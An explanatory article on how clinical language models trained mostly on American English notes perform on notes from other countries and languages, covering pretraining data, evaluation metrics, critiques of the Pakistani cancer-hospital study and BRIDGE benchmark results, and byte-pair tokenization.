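# Language and writing-style bias in clinical language models applied to health notes

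## Clinical notes, pretrained language models and what bias means

A clinical note is free text that a health worker writes in a patient's record, such as a discharge summary or the few lines a doctor types after a ward round. Language models, programs that learn the statistical patterns of text, can pull diagnoses and drugs out of such notes, summarise them and answer questions about them. Most of these models learned from text that was largely English, and the specialised medical ones picked up their hospital prose from a few American institutions. Clinical text is hard going even in English. Here is a short invented note:

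> 68F, h/o HTN, T2DM. Adm c/o SOB x3/7, no CP. CXR: b/l effusions. Started furosemide 40 mg IV BD. Cr 1.9, metformin held. Rpt U&E am.

Written out in full, the note describes a 68-year-old woman with a history of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes who came into hospital after three days of breathlessness, with no chest pain. A chest X-ray showed fluid around both lungs. The team started her on furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid through the kidneys, giving 40 milligrams into a vein twice a day. Her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was high at 1.9, so they paused her diabetes drug, metformin. They will repeat the kidney blood tests in the morning.

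The verbs have no subjects, and "CP" means chest pain here but cerebral palsy in another clinic. "3/7" is a British way of writing three days (three sevenths of a week), and an American doctor would write "BD" as "BID". A documentation style is made up of such habits of abbreviation, layout and grammar, which vary by writer, hospital and country. Most electronic records also offer fields and drop-down menus, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *A large language model for electronic health records* that filling in fields adds to clinicians' paperwork, and that clinicians still find free text more convenient for things like family history and social circumstances. A program that uses this information therefore has to be able to process free text.

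### Pretraining, fine-tuning and two kinds of model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. It needs a very large collection of text but no human labels, because the correct answers come from the text itself. The training program hides part of a passage, the model predicts the missing part, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answer a little more probable next time. The model predicts tokens, which are often fragments of words.

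An encoder model, such as Google's BERT, learns to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Yang and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens at random. Given "Started ___ 40 mg IV BD", the model gradually learns to give a higher probability to "furosemide" and a lower one to words like "paracetamol". The trained model produces a numerical representation of each token in its context, which a small extra layer can turn into labels. A generative model, such as GPT or Llama, writes text from left to right by repeatedly predicting the next token from the earlier ones and adding it to the text.

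The skew enters at this stage, even if nobody intends it. If every note in the collection came from American wards, the model would put most of its probability after "furosemide 40 mg IV" on "BID" and very little on "BD". The same can happen to whole languages. Here, a non-dominant language is a language, dialect or mixture that makes up a small share of the training text, however many people speak it. Bengali has well over two hundred million speakers but is non-dominant in nearly every collection.

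Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for one task or setting, and it takes much less computing than pretraining. The largest version of GatorTron, the model that Yang and colleagues built, took about six days to pretrain on 992 graphics processors, whereas Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, fine-tuned their medical model to answer questions in under an hour on one. Hospitals and researchers therefore tend to start with an existing pretrained model, which brings with it any gaps in its pretraining data. Users can also give a generative model a task without further training, with either no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot).

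Encoder and generative models also make different kinds of errors. When Yang and colleagues used GatorTron, an encoder, to answer questions about a record, it marked where the answer began and ended in the note, so it could pick the wrong passage but could not return words absent from the note. A generative model composes its own answer, which makes it more flexible with odd phrasing but also means it can name a drug that was never prescribed.

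### What the clinical models learned from

A clinical language model is one whose pretraining included medical literature or clinical notes. Tests on health records often use BioBERT, ClinicalBERT and GatorTron. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues released ClinicalBERT in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019). All three models are encoders and are old by the standards of 2026.

| Model | Starting point | Medical text in pretraining |
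|---|---|---|
| BioBERT (2019) | BERT, which learned from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (0.8 billion) | PubMed abstracts, 4.5 billion words; some versions add 13.5 billion words of full articles |
| ClinicalBERT (2019) | BERT or BioBERT | About 2 million notes from MIMIC-III, roughly 0.5 billion words |
| GatorTron (2022) | None; trained from scratch, with 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia in the mix | Over 82 billion words of University of Florida Health notes; PubMed, 6 billion; MIMIC-III, 0.5 billion |

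PubMed is the American index of biomedical research, so BioBERT's pretraining covered the language of journal articles but included no ward notes. MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Alsentzer and colleagues listed the use of a single hospital's notes as a limitation of their model, since care practices differ a good deal between institutions. GatorTron was trained on a far broader set of about 290 million notes, from some 2.5 million patients and more than 126 departments between 2011 and 2021. Still, about 90% of its training text came from one health system in one American state.

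A side result in the ClinicalBERT paper shows how closely a model picks up the habits of its training text. Alsentzer and colleagues tested their models on finding names and other identifying details in notes, so that a hospital could remove them. On one such test, from 2006, plain BERT scored 93.9 and ClinicalBERT, which was trained on two million real notes from MIMIC-III, scored 91.5. They suggest that the MIMIC-III notes have a standard placeholder wherever a name stood, while the test notes contain realistic invented names, so ClinicalBERT had learned to expect placeholders. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and the difference between placeholders and invented names is much smaller than a change of language.

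### The language mix of open collections

Developers of the best-known commercial models keep their training text confidential, so the evidence on language mix comes from collections with published figures. The most carefully documented is ROOTS, which BigScience, an international volunteer project, assembled to train BLOOM, an open multilingual model. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1.6-terabyte collection. English makes up 30.03% of it, Simplified Chinese about 16%, French 13% and Spanish 11%, while Portuguese and Arabic each make up a little under 5%. The rest is divided among forty other natural languages and thirteen programming languages. The African language group, excluding Arabic, totals 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03% of the collection.

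That collection was meant to be multilingual, and its languages were chosen largely according to who volunteered. The more recent pretraining text for *MrBERT* (2026), a family of multilingual encoders, is much more heavily English. Of its 6.11 trillion tokens, 4.12 trillion (67%) are English, followed by Spanish at 8.6%. Irish makes up 0.01%, and the published breakdown has no entry for Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Chinese.

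In *Towards building multilingual language model for medicine*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2024) present MMedC, a medical dataset of 25.5 billion tokens in six languages. Their article rounds the English share to 42%. The dataset's Hugging Face page, *MMedC*, lists 10.56 billion English tokens (41.4%), followed by Chinese (18.6%), Spanish (17.1%), French (8.2%), Japanese (8.0%) and Russian (6.6%). *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* (Han, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists 17.1% as the French share, whereas the dataset page lists it as the Spanish share.

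A small share of an enormous collection can be a lot of text. The Spanish portion of *MrBERT*'s pretraining is about twenty times the size of all of MMedC. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why newer general models did better across languages even though English still dominated their training. It is not clear from the general collections how much of their Spanish or Russian is medical, or what kind of medical text it is. MMedC's contents are a hint. About 98% of it is either textbooks or web text that Qiu and colleagues filtered with a list of 200 medical terms per language, and two-thirds of the textbook tokens are English. French textbooks contribute 0.02 billion tokens and Japanese ones almost none. MMedC contains hardly any ward notes. The notes used to train GatorTron, from one Florida health system, contain more than three times as many words as MMedC has tokens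 in all six languages.

### How a model marks up a note, and how researchers score it

Much of the work in this field concerns extraction, which means finding each mention of a disease, drug or test and naming its type. The usual method gives every token one of three kinds of label: B for the beginning of a concept, I for a token inside one, and O for everything outside. Take one finding from the invented note, written out in full:

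| Chest | X-ray | showed | bilateral | pleural | effusions | ; | started | furosemide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-test | I-test | O | B-problem | I-problem | I-problem | O | O | B-treatment |

The B label matters when two concepts are adjacent. In "continue metformin aspirin", a second B marks aspirin as a separate drug rather than part of the first. Three types of concept give seven possible labels (a B and an I for each, plus O), and nine types give nineteen.

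To fine-tune an encoder for this, researchers add a layer that gives each token a score C for every label and converts the scores into probabilities: the probability of label i is e^Ci divided by the sum of e^Cj over all labels j. If the scores for B, I and O are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. In this example, the penalty is 0.41 if the correct label is B and 2.41 if it is O, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties and lead to the largest corrections.

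Scoring compares the model's finds with those of human experts. Suppose the experts marked 20 problems in a batch of notes, and the model marked 16, of which 12 match the experts'. Three numbers follow:

- Precision, the share of the model's finds that are right, is 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall, the share of the true items that the model found, is 12/20 = 0.60.
- The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.90/1.35 = 0.67.

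Accuracy, the share of tokens labeled correctly, overstates how well models find concepts because most tokens in a note lie outside any concept. If the correct label for nine in ten tokens is O (outside), a program that labels every token O is 90% accurate but finds no concepts.

The phrase a model marks usually has to match the reference exactly to count as correct. Yang and colleagues give the example of "a mildly dilated ascending aorta", which GatorTron marked in full while ClinicalBERT marked only "mildly dilated". Under exact matching, ClinicalBERT's answer counts as two errors, a false positive and a false negative, though a doctor might have understood it well enough.

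Free-text answers need other measures. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital and used the two most common measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in the model's answer that also occur in a reference answer, with a penalty for answers that are too short. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the two answers share in the same order, with gaps allowed, relative to the answers' lengths.

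Both metrics compare wording, and a single word can change the clinical meaning. If the reference is "furosemide 40 mg twice daily", the answer "40 mg of furosemide BD" is correct but shares only two of five words in order, "40 mg", so its ROUGE-L is 0.4. The answer "furosemide 80 mg twice daily" doubles the dose but shares four of five words in order, so it scores 0.8. An answer written in a different style from the reference can therefore score lower for its style alone.

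Three American benchmarks, public test sets on which researchers compare models, supply most of the published scores:

- i2b2 2010 contains hospital notes in which experts marked problems, treatments and tests. The notes came from Partners HealthCare, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh notes have since gone, which leaves 170 notes for training and 256 for testing, according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*.
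- n2c2 2018 is about medication. Its nine labels cover the drug, its strength, form, dosage, route, frequency and duration, the reason for giving it, and any adverse event.
- emrQA pairs questions with passages from patient records, for example which of a patient's laboratory results bear on a diagnosis of diabetes.

Beth Israel Deaconess supplied notes to i2b2 2010 and is also the source of MIMIC-III, on which ClinicalBERT was pretrained. Alsentzer and colleagues acknowledged that two of their five test sets drew partly or wholly on MIMIC notes, and that they had not removed those notes from the pretraining text. They judged the effect negligible because the overlap was so small compared with the two million notes. That may be true for memorised passages, but a small overlap does not rule out an effect from the hospital's house style, which the test and pretraining notes share. A high score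 on these benchmarks shows that a model can handle American hospital notes, in some cases from the same hospital as its pretraining data.

### Three meanings of bias

Researchers in this field use the word bias for three different things, often within one article.

Bias most often means a performance gap, a lower score on some texts than on others. Hasheminasab and colleagues use "potential bias" in this sense, for the drop they saw when models fine-tuned on the American benchmarks were tested on the Pakistani notes. Such a gap is easy to measure but hard to interpret. The lower-scoring notes may be in a non-dominant language, but they may also be shorter, describe sicker patients, or have reference labels from less practised annotators, and any of these can lower the score.

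Bias can also mean errors that lean in one direction, which is closer to the statistical sense of the word. A comparison of F1 scores can miss this kind of bias completely. In the earlier example, the experts mark 20 problems and the model marks 16, 12 of them correctly, so it misses 8 real problems and wrongly marks 4. At a second hospital the experts also mark 20 problems, but the same model marks 25, 15 of them correctly, so it misses 5 and wrongly marks 10. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and recall rises from 0.60 to 0.75, but the F1 score is 0.67 at both hospitals. On the Pakistani notes, the benchmark-trained GatorTron also tended to mark too much, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64 for problems, tests and treatments. The content of the errors can lean in one direction too. A model that turned every dosing abbreviation it did not recognise into "once daily" would err almost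 entirely towards too little medicine.

The third meaning of bias is worse outcomes for some patients, such as a later diagnosis, a wrong dose, or losing a place on a programme to someone else. Propagated bias occurs only when a skew in the training data affects a model's outputs and those outputs then affect people's decisions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to list patients for a heart failure clinic, and the model misses more cases in notes that mix Urdu with English. With the same F1 score, the model's misses may harm nobody if a nurse reviews every chart, but they leave patients without care if the list alone decides who is invited.

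Han and colleagues move quickly from the first meaning of bias to the third. They had GPT-4o translate 442 medical licensing exam questions into four languages and tested four models on them, the newest being Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by 10.29% in Arabic, 7.24% in Bengali and under 1% in Portuguese. They conclude that people who use such models in these languages may face higher health risks. That may be true, but the experiment included no patients, notes or advice that anyone could follow, and they acknowledge that translation errors could account for some of the drop. To establish harm, a study would have to trace how a model's output affected a decision and how that decision affected a patient. Equal scores would not rule out harm either, because two groups can have the same number of errors but differ in how serious those errors are. A missed penicillin allergy and a missed mention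 of old eczema each count as one error.

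## Accuracy on notes from other countries and languages

Hasheminasab and colleagues took their Pakistani notes from the Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital and Research Centre, whose network covers 70 cities and holds records on 8.2 million patients. They randomly selected 200 notes from 2020 and 2021, one per patient. Fifty were discharge summaries, and the other 150 were SOAP notes, which record the patient's complaints (subjective), the findings (objective), an assessment and a plan. Six clinicians, including resident doctors, marked up the notes and settled disagreements by majority vote, and a supervising doctor checked the result. The article does not state the notes' language, so its results are evidence about notes from another country but not necessarily about notes in another language.

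The team tested four encoders: GatorTron (in a version far smaller than the largest), ClinicalBERT, BioBERT and BioMegatron, which learned from Wikipedia, news, other web text and PubMed. They fine-tuned each one separately on the American benchmarks and on the Pakistani notes, then tested both versions on both kinds of note. This allowed external validation, which means testing a model on data from a different source than its training data. The three tasks were marking problems, tests and treatments (three labels), marking medication details (nine labels), and answering questions about a record. In the table, "US → Pakistan" means fine-tuned on American data and tested on Pakistani notes.

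| Task and score | Model | US → US | US → Pakistan | Pakistan → Pakistan | Pakistan → US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, F1 | GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| | BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Nine labels, F1 | GatorTron | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
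| | ClinicalBERT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| | BioBERT | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Questions, ROUGE-L | GatorTron | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| | BioMegatron | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| | BioBERT | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The models fine-tuned on American notes scored 0.15 to 0.26 lower on Pakistani notes in the three-label task, 0.16 to 0.19 lower in the nine-label task, and 0.35 to 0.64 lower in question answering. A hospital that bought one of these models based on its benchmark scores would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on Pakistani notes.

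Local fine-tuning recovered much of the loss. On the Pakistani notes, it raised F1 by 12 to 20 points with three labels and by 8 to 15 with nine, and it raised ROUGE-L by 27 to 50 points. Fine-tuning took only about an hour and a half on one graphics processor for each extraction task and three hours for question answering. Labelling the notes took longer, and the paper describes it as demanding work for busy clinicians.

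### What caused the loss

Hasheminasab and colleagues attribute the drop to bias in the models' training data, most of which came from rich countries. The fourth column of scores makes this doubtful as the main explanation. Both versions of GatorTron had the same pretraining, largely on notes from Florida, yet the version fine-tuned on Pakistani notes scored 0.42 on American ones, the lowest F1 in the table. If American pretraining were the main problem, a model should do fairly well when it returns to American notes. In all eight extraction comparisons (four models, two sets of labels), scores fell more when models moved from Pakistani to American notes than the other way. In question answering, the larger drop was on Pakistani notes.

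One reason for the larger losses may be smaller training sets. The American extraction sets contain about nine times as many labelled tokens as the Pakistani ones, and models trained on few examples tend to do worse on unfamiliar text.

Labelling habits are another likely cause, and precision and recall give weak evidence of this. Like GatorTron, the other three models fine-tuned on American data marked too many phrases in Pakistani notes. BioMegatron's three-label precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.77. Every model fine-tuned on Pakistani data marked too few phrases in American notes, where BioMegatron's precision was 0.63 and its recall 0.53. This would be expected if the American annotators marked more phrases as concepts than the Pakistani clinicians did. For example, in "nausea settled after two days", one team might mark "nausea" as a problem, and another might leave it out because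 it has gone. A model trained on the first team's labels would make an error under the second team's rules, even if it interpreted the sentence correctly. The same pattern could also arise if American notes mention more problems and tests per line.

The notes also came from a cancer hospital and were mostly SOAP notes, so the patients, drugs and layout differed from those in the American sets. In a label-by-label comparison, GatorTron's errors changed least between countries for treatments in the three-label task, and for drug names, drug forms and dosing frequency in the nine-label task. That makes sense for drug names, which vary little between countries. It is more surprising for frequency, since one would expect differences in abbreviations, such as "BD" and "BID", to cause errors.

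After local fine-tuning, the three-label scores were only 3 to 6 points below the same models' scores on American notes. With nine labels, the gap was 4 to 5 points for three of the models and 10 for GatorTron. Some of the remaining gap could come from the smaller training set. A cleaner test of the paper's explanation would have one team of annotators label American and Pakistani notes under the same rules, and would include an encoder pretrained on Pakistani notes. Without that test, the study is good evidence that a model can fail badly in a new hospital, but weak evidence that its American pretraining is the reason.

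### GPT-3.5 on the same notes

The team also tested GPT-3.5, OpenAI's general model from the early days of ChatGPT, on the tasks without fine-tuning it. GPT-3.5 scored higher on the Pakistani notes than on the American benchmarks, with an F1 of 0.91 against 0.77 for three labels and 0.89 against 0.75 for nine, and a ROUGE-L of 0.74 against 0.63.

Hasheminasab and colleagues offer some reasons, which they call speculative. GPT-3.5 learned from a large and varied collection of text that went well beyond medicine, which may have made it less sensitive to an unfamiliar style. OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions and used people's ratings to improve its answers, which may help it interpret loosely written notes. They think it did worse than the encoders on the benchmarks because those reward exact phrase boundaries and exact wording. This last reason explains why GPT-3.5 trailed the encoders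 on American notes, but not why it did better on the Pakistani ones, which the team scored with the same measures.

There is also a problem with the extraction scores. GPT-3.5's accuracy is identical to its recall, to four decimal places, on both tasks and in both countries. Averaging the recall for each label, weighted by the number of tokens with that label, would produce this match. If n_i tokens have label i, the model gets c_i of them right, and there are N tokens in total, the weighted average is the sum of (n_i/N) × (c_i/n_i). The n_i cancels, leaving the total number of correct tokens divided by N, which is the accuracy.

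The three-label result on Pakistani notes suggests the same thing. GPT-3.5's F1 of 0.910 is below both its precision (0.921) and its recall (0.912), which can happen when F1 is an average of separate F1 scores but not when it is calculated from those two numbers. The encoders' recall and accuracy differ widely, so the team seems to have scored them by another method. If so, GPT-3.5's 0.91 cannot be ranked against the encoders' 0.78 to 0.83, and the result does not show that an off-the-shelf chatbot beat four locally tuned models. In question answering, where there is no sign of a different method, all four encoders scored higher than GPT-3.5.

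### Errors in the published figures

The article has other inconsistencies. On the nine-label test from American to Pakistani notes, GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical precision, recall, F1, accuracy and margins of error to the last printed digit, which two different models would not produce. On the American nine-label test, ClinicalBERT's accuracy of 0.9934 is the same as GatorTron's and falls outside the range printed beside it (0.9859 to 0.9875). Somebody probably copied GatorTron's figures into ClinicalBERT's column in both places, so ClinicalBERT's 0.78 in the table above is unreliable.

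The size of the test set is also unclear. The article's text says the team used 80% of the Pakistani notes for training and 20% for testing, which would mean 40 test notes. But a table lists 60% for training, 10% for tuning and 30% for testing, which would mean 60 test notes.

The abstract reports that local fine-tuning raised F1 by 7.5% to 15%, but these figures are differences in points, and the range omits the largest gain, GatorTron's 20 points on the three-label task. An earlier draft from June 2024 by Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, *Assessing equitable use of large language models for clinical decision support*, gave the three-label gain as 16% to 27%, although the locally tuned scores in its text are the same as in the final article. The draft's range is close to the 15 to 26 points that the models lost when moved from American to Pakistani notes, so its abstract may have reported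 the loss as the gain. The draft also called the models "biased", while the published version calls them "unreliable", which fits the evidence better.

These errors don't change the main pattern, which holds for BioMegatron and BioBERT alone, but they make it unwise to rely on small differences between the models.

### BRIDGE, a benchmark in nine languages

In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 generative models, from small open models to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on 87 tasks from 59 existing datasets in nine languages. The tasks include labelling a note with a diagnosis, extracting drugs, assigning billing codes, answering questions and writing summaries. Sixty-eight tasks use health records or published case reports, and the other 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors, which are closer to patient messages than to notes. Wu, Gu and colleagues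 describe all the material as real clinical text, but the notes in all three Norwegian tasks, from a collection called NorSynthClinical, are invented.

Each model did every task in three ways, which were zero-shot, with five worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The researchers scored labelling tasks by accuracy, extraction by F1 and free text by an average of three ROUGE measures, and averaged these into an overall score out of 100. The best zero-shot score was 44.8, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best score in any setting was 55.5, from Gemini 1.5 Pro with five examples.

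The average of 55.5 combines measures that have little to do with one another, so it does not mean that answers were right a little over half the time. With no examples, the best model for each type of task scored 87.6 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 70.9 on labelling texts, 18.4 on answering questions and 9.9 on medical coding. The score for questions comes from ROUGE, so a low figure does not necessarily mean wrong answers. Wu and colleagues did not test doctors on the same tasks, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

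Publicity for the benchmark has overinterpreted the score. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the work took place, contrasts a score of 92 on medical exams with 44.8 on BRIDGE and attributes both to the same model. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) repeated the contrast in June. In the 2025 paper, DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on exams and 44.2 on BRIDGE, while the 44.8 is Gemini's. More importantly, the two scores are not comparable, because the exam score measures accuracy and the BRIDGE score combines accuracy, F1 and ROUGE. Models may well do worse on notes than on exams, but the gap between 92 and 44.8 does not measure by how much.

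### Why the language averages mislead

Wu and colleagues also averaged each model's zero-shot scores within each language. Their supplement prints these averages under the wrong headings. The headings run alphabetically by two-letter code (DE for German, EN, ES and so on), while the scores run alphabetically by the languages' English names, starting with Chinese. The task-by-task scores on the project's live leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), make the slip plain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's four German tasks average 60.6, which the supplement lists as French, and its 14 Spanish tasks average 29.1, which the supplement lists as Chinese. The main text of the paper names the right leaders for each language. With the headings corrected, the scores are:

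| Language | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4 | 64.9 | DeepSeek-R1, 65.7 |
| Portuguese | 3 | 61.6 | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, 66.7 |
| German | 4 | 60.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.6 |
| Norwegian | 3 | 48.8 | GPT-4o, 54.1 |
| English | 35 | 47.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 47.3 |
| Chinese | 16 | 45.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 45.3 |
| French | 3 | 38.8 | Qwen2.5-72B, 50.0 |
| Japanese | 5 | 35.3 | GPT-4o, 37.4 |
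| Spanish | 14 | 29.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29.1 |

Gemini scored much higher in Russian and Portuguese than in English, and lowest in Spanish, which is one of the best-represented languages in most training collections. The scores rank this way because each language has different tasks, so they don't show how well Gemini handles each language. Eight of the 87 tasks involve assigning standard medical codes, which every model does badly, and seven of those eight are in Spanish. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 9 on those seven tasks and 49 on the other seven Spanish tasks, slightly higher than its English average.

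By contrast, the choice of tasks happens to favour Portuguese. Two of its three tasks are predicting hospitalisation and predicting death, and a model can do well at predicting death simply because most patients survive. The Norwegian average combines scores of 82 for finding identifying details, 57 for marking concepts and 8 for linking those concepts, all on invented notes.

The language of the instructions also varied, since Wu and colleagues kept a task's original-language instructions where they had them and used English for the rest. They acknowledge that the mix of tasks differs by language, but they also treat each language's average as a sign of a model's ability in that language. The averages are safe only for comparing models within a single language, where all the models did the same tasks.

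The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard* is better suited to comparing languages. It uses the same medical tasks in English, Italian, Slovak, Slovenian, Polish and Greek, and runs each task with several prompts so that the result does not depend on the wording of one prompt.

### Medical models trained mainly on English

Wu and colleagues report that medical models centred on English, such as MeLLaMA and BioMistral, do comparatively poorly in other languages. However, the scores for MeLLaMA, which researchers at the University of Florida built on Meta's Llama 2, do not support the idea that English medical training made it worse in those languages.

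On the English tasks, the largest MeLLaMA scored 35.8 and the chat version of Llama 2 of the same size scored 30.8. MeLLaMA was also ahead in all eight other languages, by 3 points in Norwegian and by 10 or more in Chinese, German and Portuguese. So MeLLaMA's extra training helped in every language tested, but medical text may not account for all of the gain, because the two chat versions also differ in how their makers trained them to follow instructions.

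MeLLaMA trailed Llama 3.1, a newer general model of the same size, by 7 points in English, 4 to 8 points in seven other languages, and 25 points in German. Apart from German, the gap was about the same in English as in the other languages, which suggests that MeLLaMA trailed mainly because it is older.

Medical models in BRIDGE also usually scored below general models, which Wu and colleagues attributed to outdated base models, training text drawn more from journals than from medical records, and too much training on exam questions. Google's MedGemma, which builds on the more recent Gemma 3, was an exception. It scored 40.8 against 39.9 for Gemma 3, but a difference that small could be due to chance. A medical label alone is therefore a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model, even for notes in English.

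### Five examples

Adding five randomly chosen worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, 64 of them by more than a fifth. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5. Some of the weaker medical models gained the most, with Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B rising from 14.2 to 33.1 and Meditron-70B from 15.7 to 32.1. MeLLaMA barely changed, going from 32.3 to 32.9. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most scores, and only 11 models improved, all slightly.

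Five examples can show a model the expected format and which phrases the annotators counted, but they cannot teach it much medicine or Japanese. Format matters in BRIDGE because the scoring program treats a badly formatted answer as invalid and replaces it with a random label in classification tasks and a blank in other tasks.

The annotators' habits matter at least as much, as results on the American i2b2 2010 notes, which are also part of BRIDGE, suggest. With no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an F1 of 48 out of 100 on marking the concepts in those notes. The small encoders in the Pakistani study, fine-tuned on labelled notes from the same collection, scored 84 to 87. The scoring rules may differ in detail, but Gemini certainly has broader medical knowledge. It had not been shown what these annotators wanted marked. Not knowing the local annotation rules can therefore explain a large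 part of a low zero-shot score, even in English. It can also explain much of the loss on Pakistani notes, where about 120 labelled notes were enough to recover most of it.

Examples might help more in some languages than in others, but the paper's language averages cover only prompts without them.

### The same test in English and Russian

BRIDGE contains one pair of tasks that keeps the content the same and changes only the language. MedNLI consists of pairs of English sentences, the first from an American clinical note. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. "Cr 1.9, metformin held" contradicts "the patient's kidney function is normal", for example. RuMedNLI is a full Russian translation of the set. Wu and colleagues found that every model did better in English. The leaderboard's zero-shot accuracies for some of the stronger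 models are:

| Model | English | Russian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.4 | 85.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 84.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8 | 83.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.3 | 83.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 81.8 | 81.5 | 0.3 |

Small and old models had wider gaps. Even with five examples, the smallest Llama 2 scored 60.5 in English and 53.3 in Russian, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.0 and 59.2.

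A three-point gap means about three extra mistakes in every hundred pairs. The gap is consistent enough to be real, though translation errors may account for some of it. It is far smaller than the 15 to 26 points that the encoders lost between American and Pakistani notes. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the idea that a new hospital with new annotators can lower a model's accuracy more than a new language does.

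The Russian test is easy for two reasons. Its sentences are translated from American notes, so they lack the abbreviations and habits of Russian doctors, and Russian has plenty of training text. BRIDGE has no tasks in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Arabic or any African language, where the gaps are probably wider. Testing models on the same cases in more languages is the best way to find out.

### Newer models

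Researchers at Mass General Brigham published BRIDGE, which tested 95 models, in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital maintain its leaderboard, which covered 107 models by its 8 April 2026 update. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model not tested in the paper, ranked first with both plain instructions (46.7) and step-by-step reasoning (45.9). It scored higher than the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and is small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines.

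The commercial models named on the BRIDGE leaderboard are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to 2.5, all old by the end of 2026. The results therefore can't show how well the strongest current models handle notes in any of BRIDGE's nine languages, and the gaps may have narrowed.

Gemma 4 offers only a little evidence on that. Its overall score is about two points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its gap between English and Russian is slightly wider. It also averaged 7 on the seven Spanish coding tasks, compared with Gemini's 9.

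## How medical words outside English are split into tokens

Some of the gap between languages may arise before a model processes the text, when a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The model receives a list of numbers, one per token. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before pretraining, and it usually has between 30,000 and 260,000 entries. The tokenizer splits any word that is not in the vocabulary into several tokens.

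### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Most generative models use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from a sample of text. It first splits every word into single characters and counts each pair of neighbouring tokens. It then joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds that token to the vocabulary, and repeats the count until the vocabulary reaches a set size.

Suppose the sample contains "cancer" six times, "ulcer" four times, "can" three times, and "kanker", the Dutch word for cancer, twice. These words use eight different letters, so a vocabulary of thirteen tokens has room for five merges.

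| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | "cancer" becomes | "kanker" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | c · a · n · c · e · r | k · a · n · k · e · r |
| 1 | e + r | 12 | c · a · n · c · er | k · a · n · k · er |
| 2 | a + n | 11 | c · an · c · er | k · an · k · er |
| 3 | c + er | 10 | c · an · cer | k · an · k · er |
| 4 | c + an | 9 | can · cer | k · an · k · er |
| 5 | can + cer | 6 | cancer | k · an · k · er |

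"Cancer" becomes one token and "kanker" becomes four (k, an, k, er). The rarer English word "ulcer" takes three (u, l, cer), and two more merges would make it a single token before "kanker" was split into fewer tokens. The Dutch word benefited a little because it could reuse "an" and "er". A Hindi word would have shared no letters with the English words and would have stayed split into single characters.

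Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can represent any character. They then merge frequent pairs into single tokens. An English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, so a Hindi letter whose bytes were never merged can become three tokens. BERT uses a related method, WordPiece. It also merges pairs but chooses them by a likelihood score rather than by frequency (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*).

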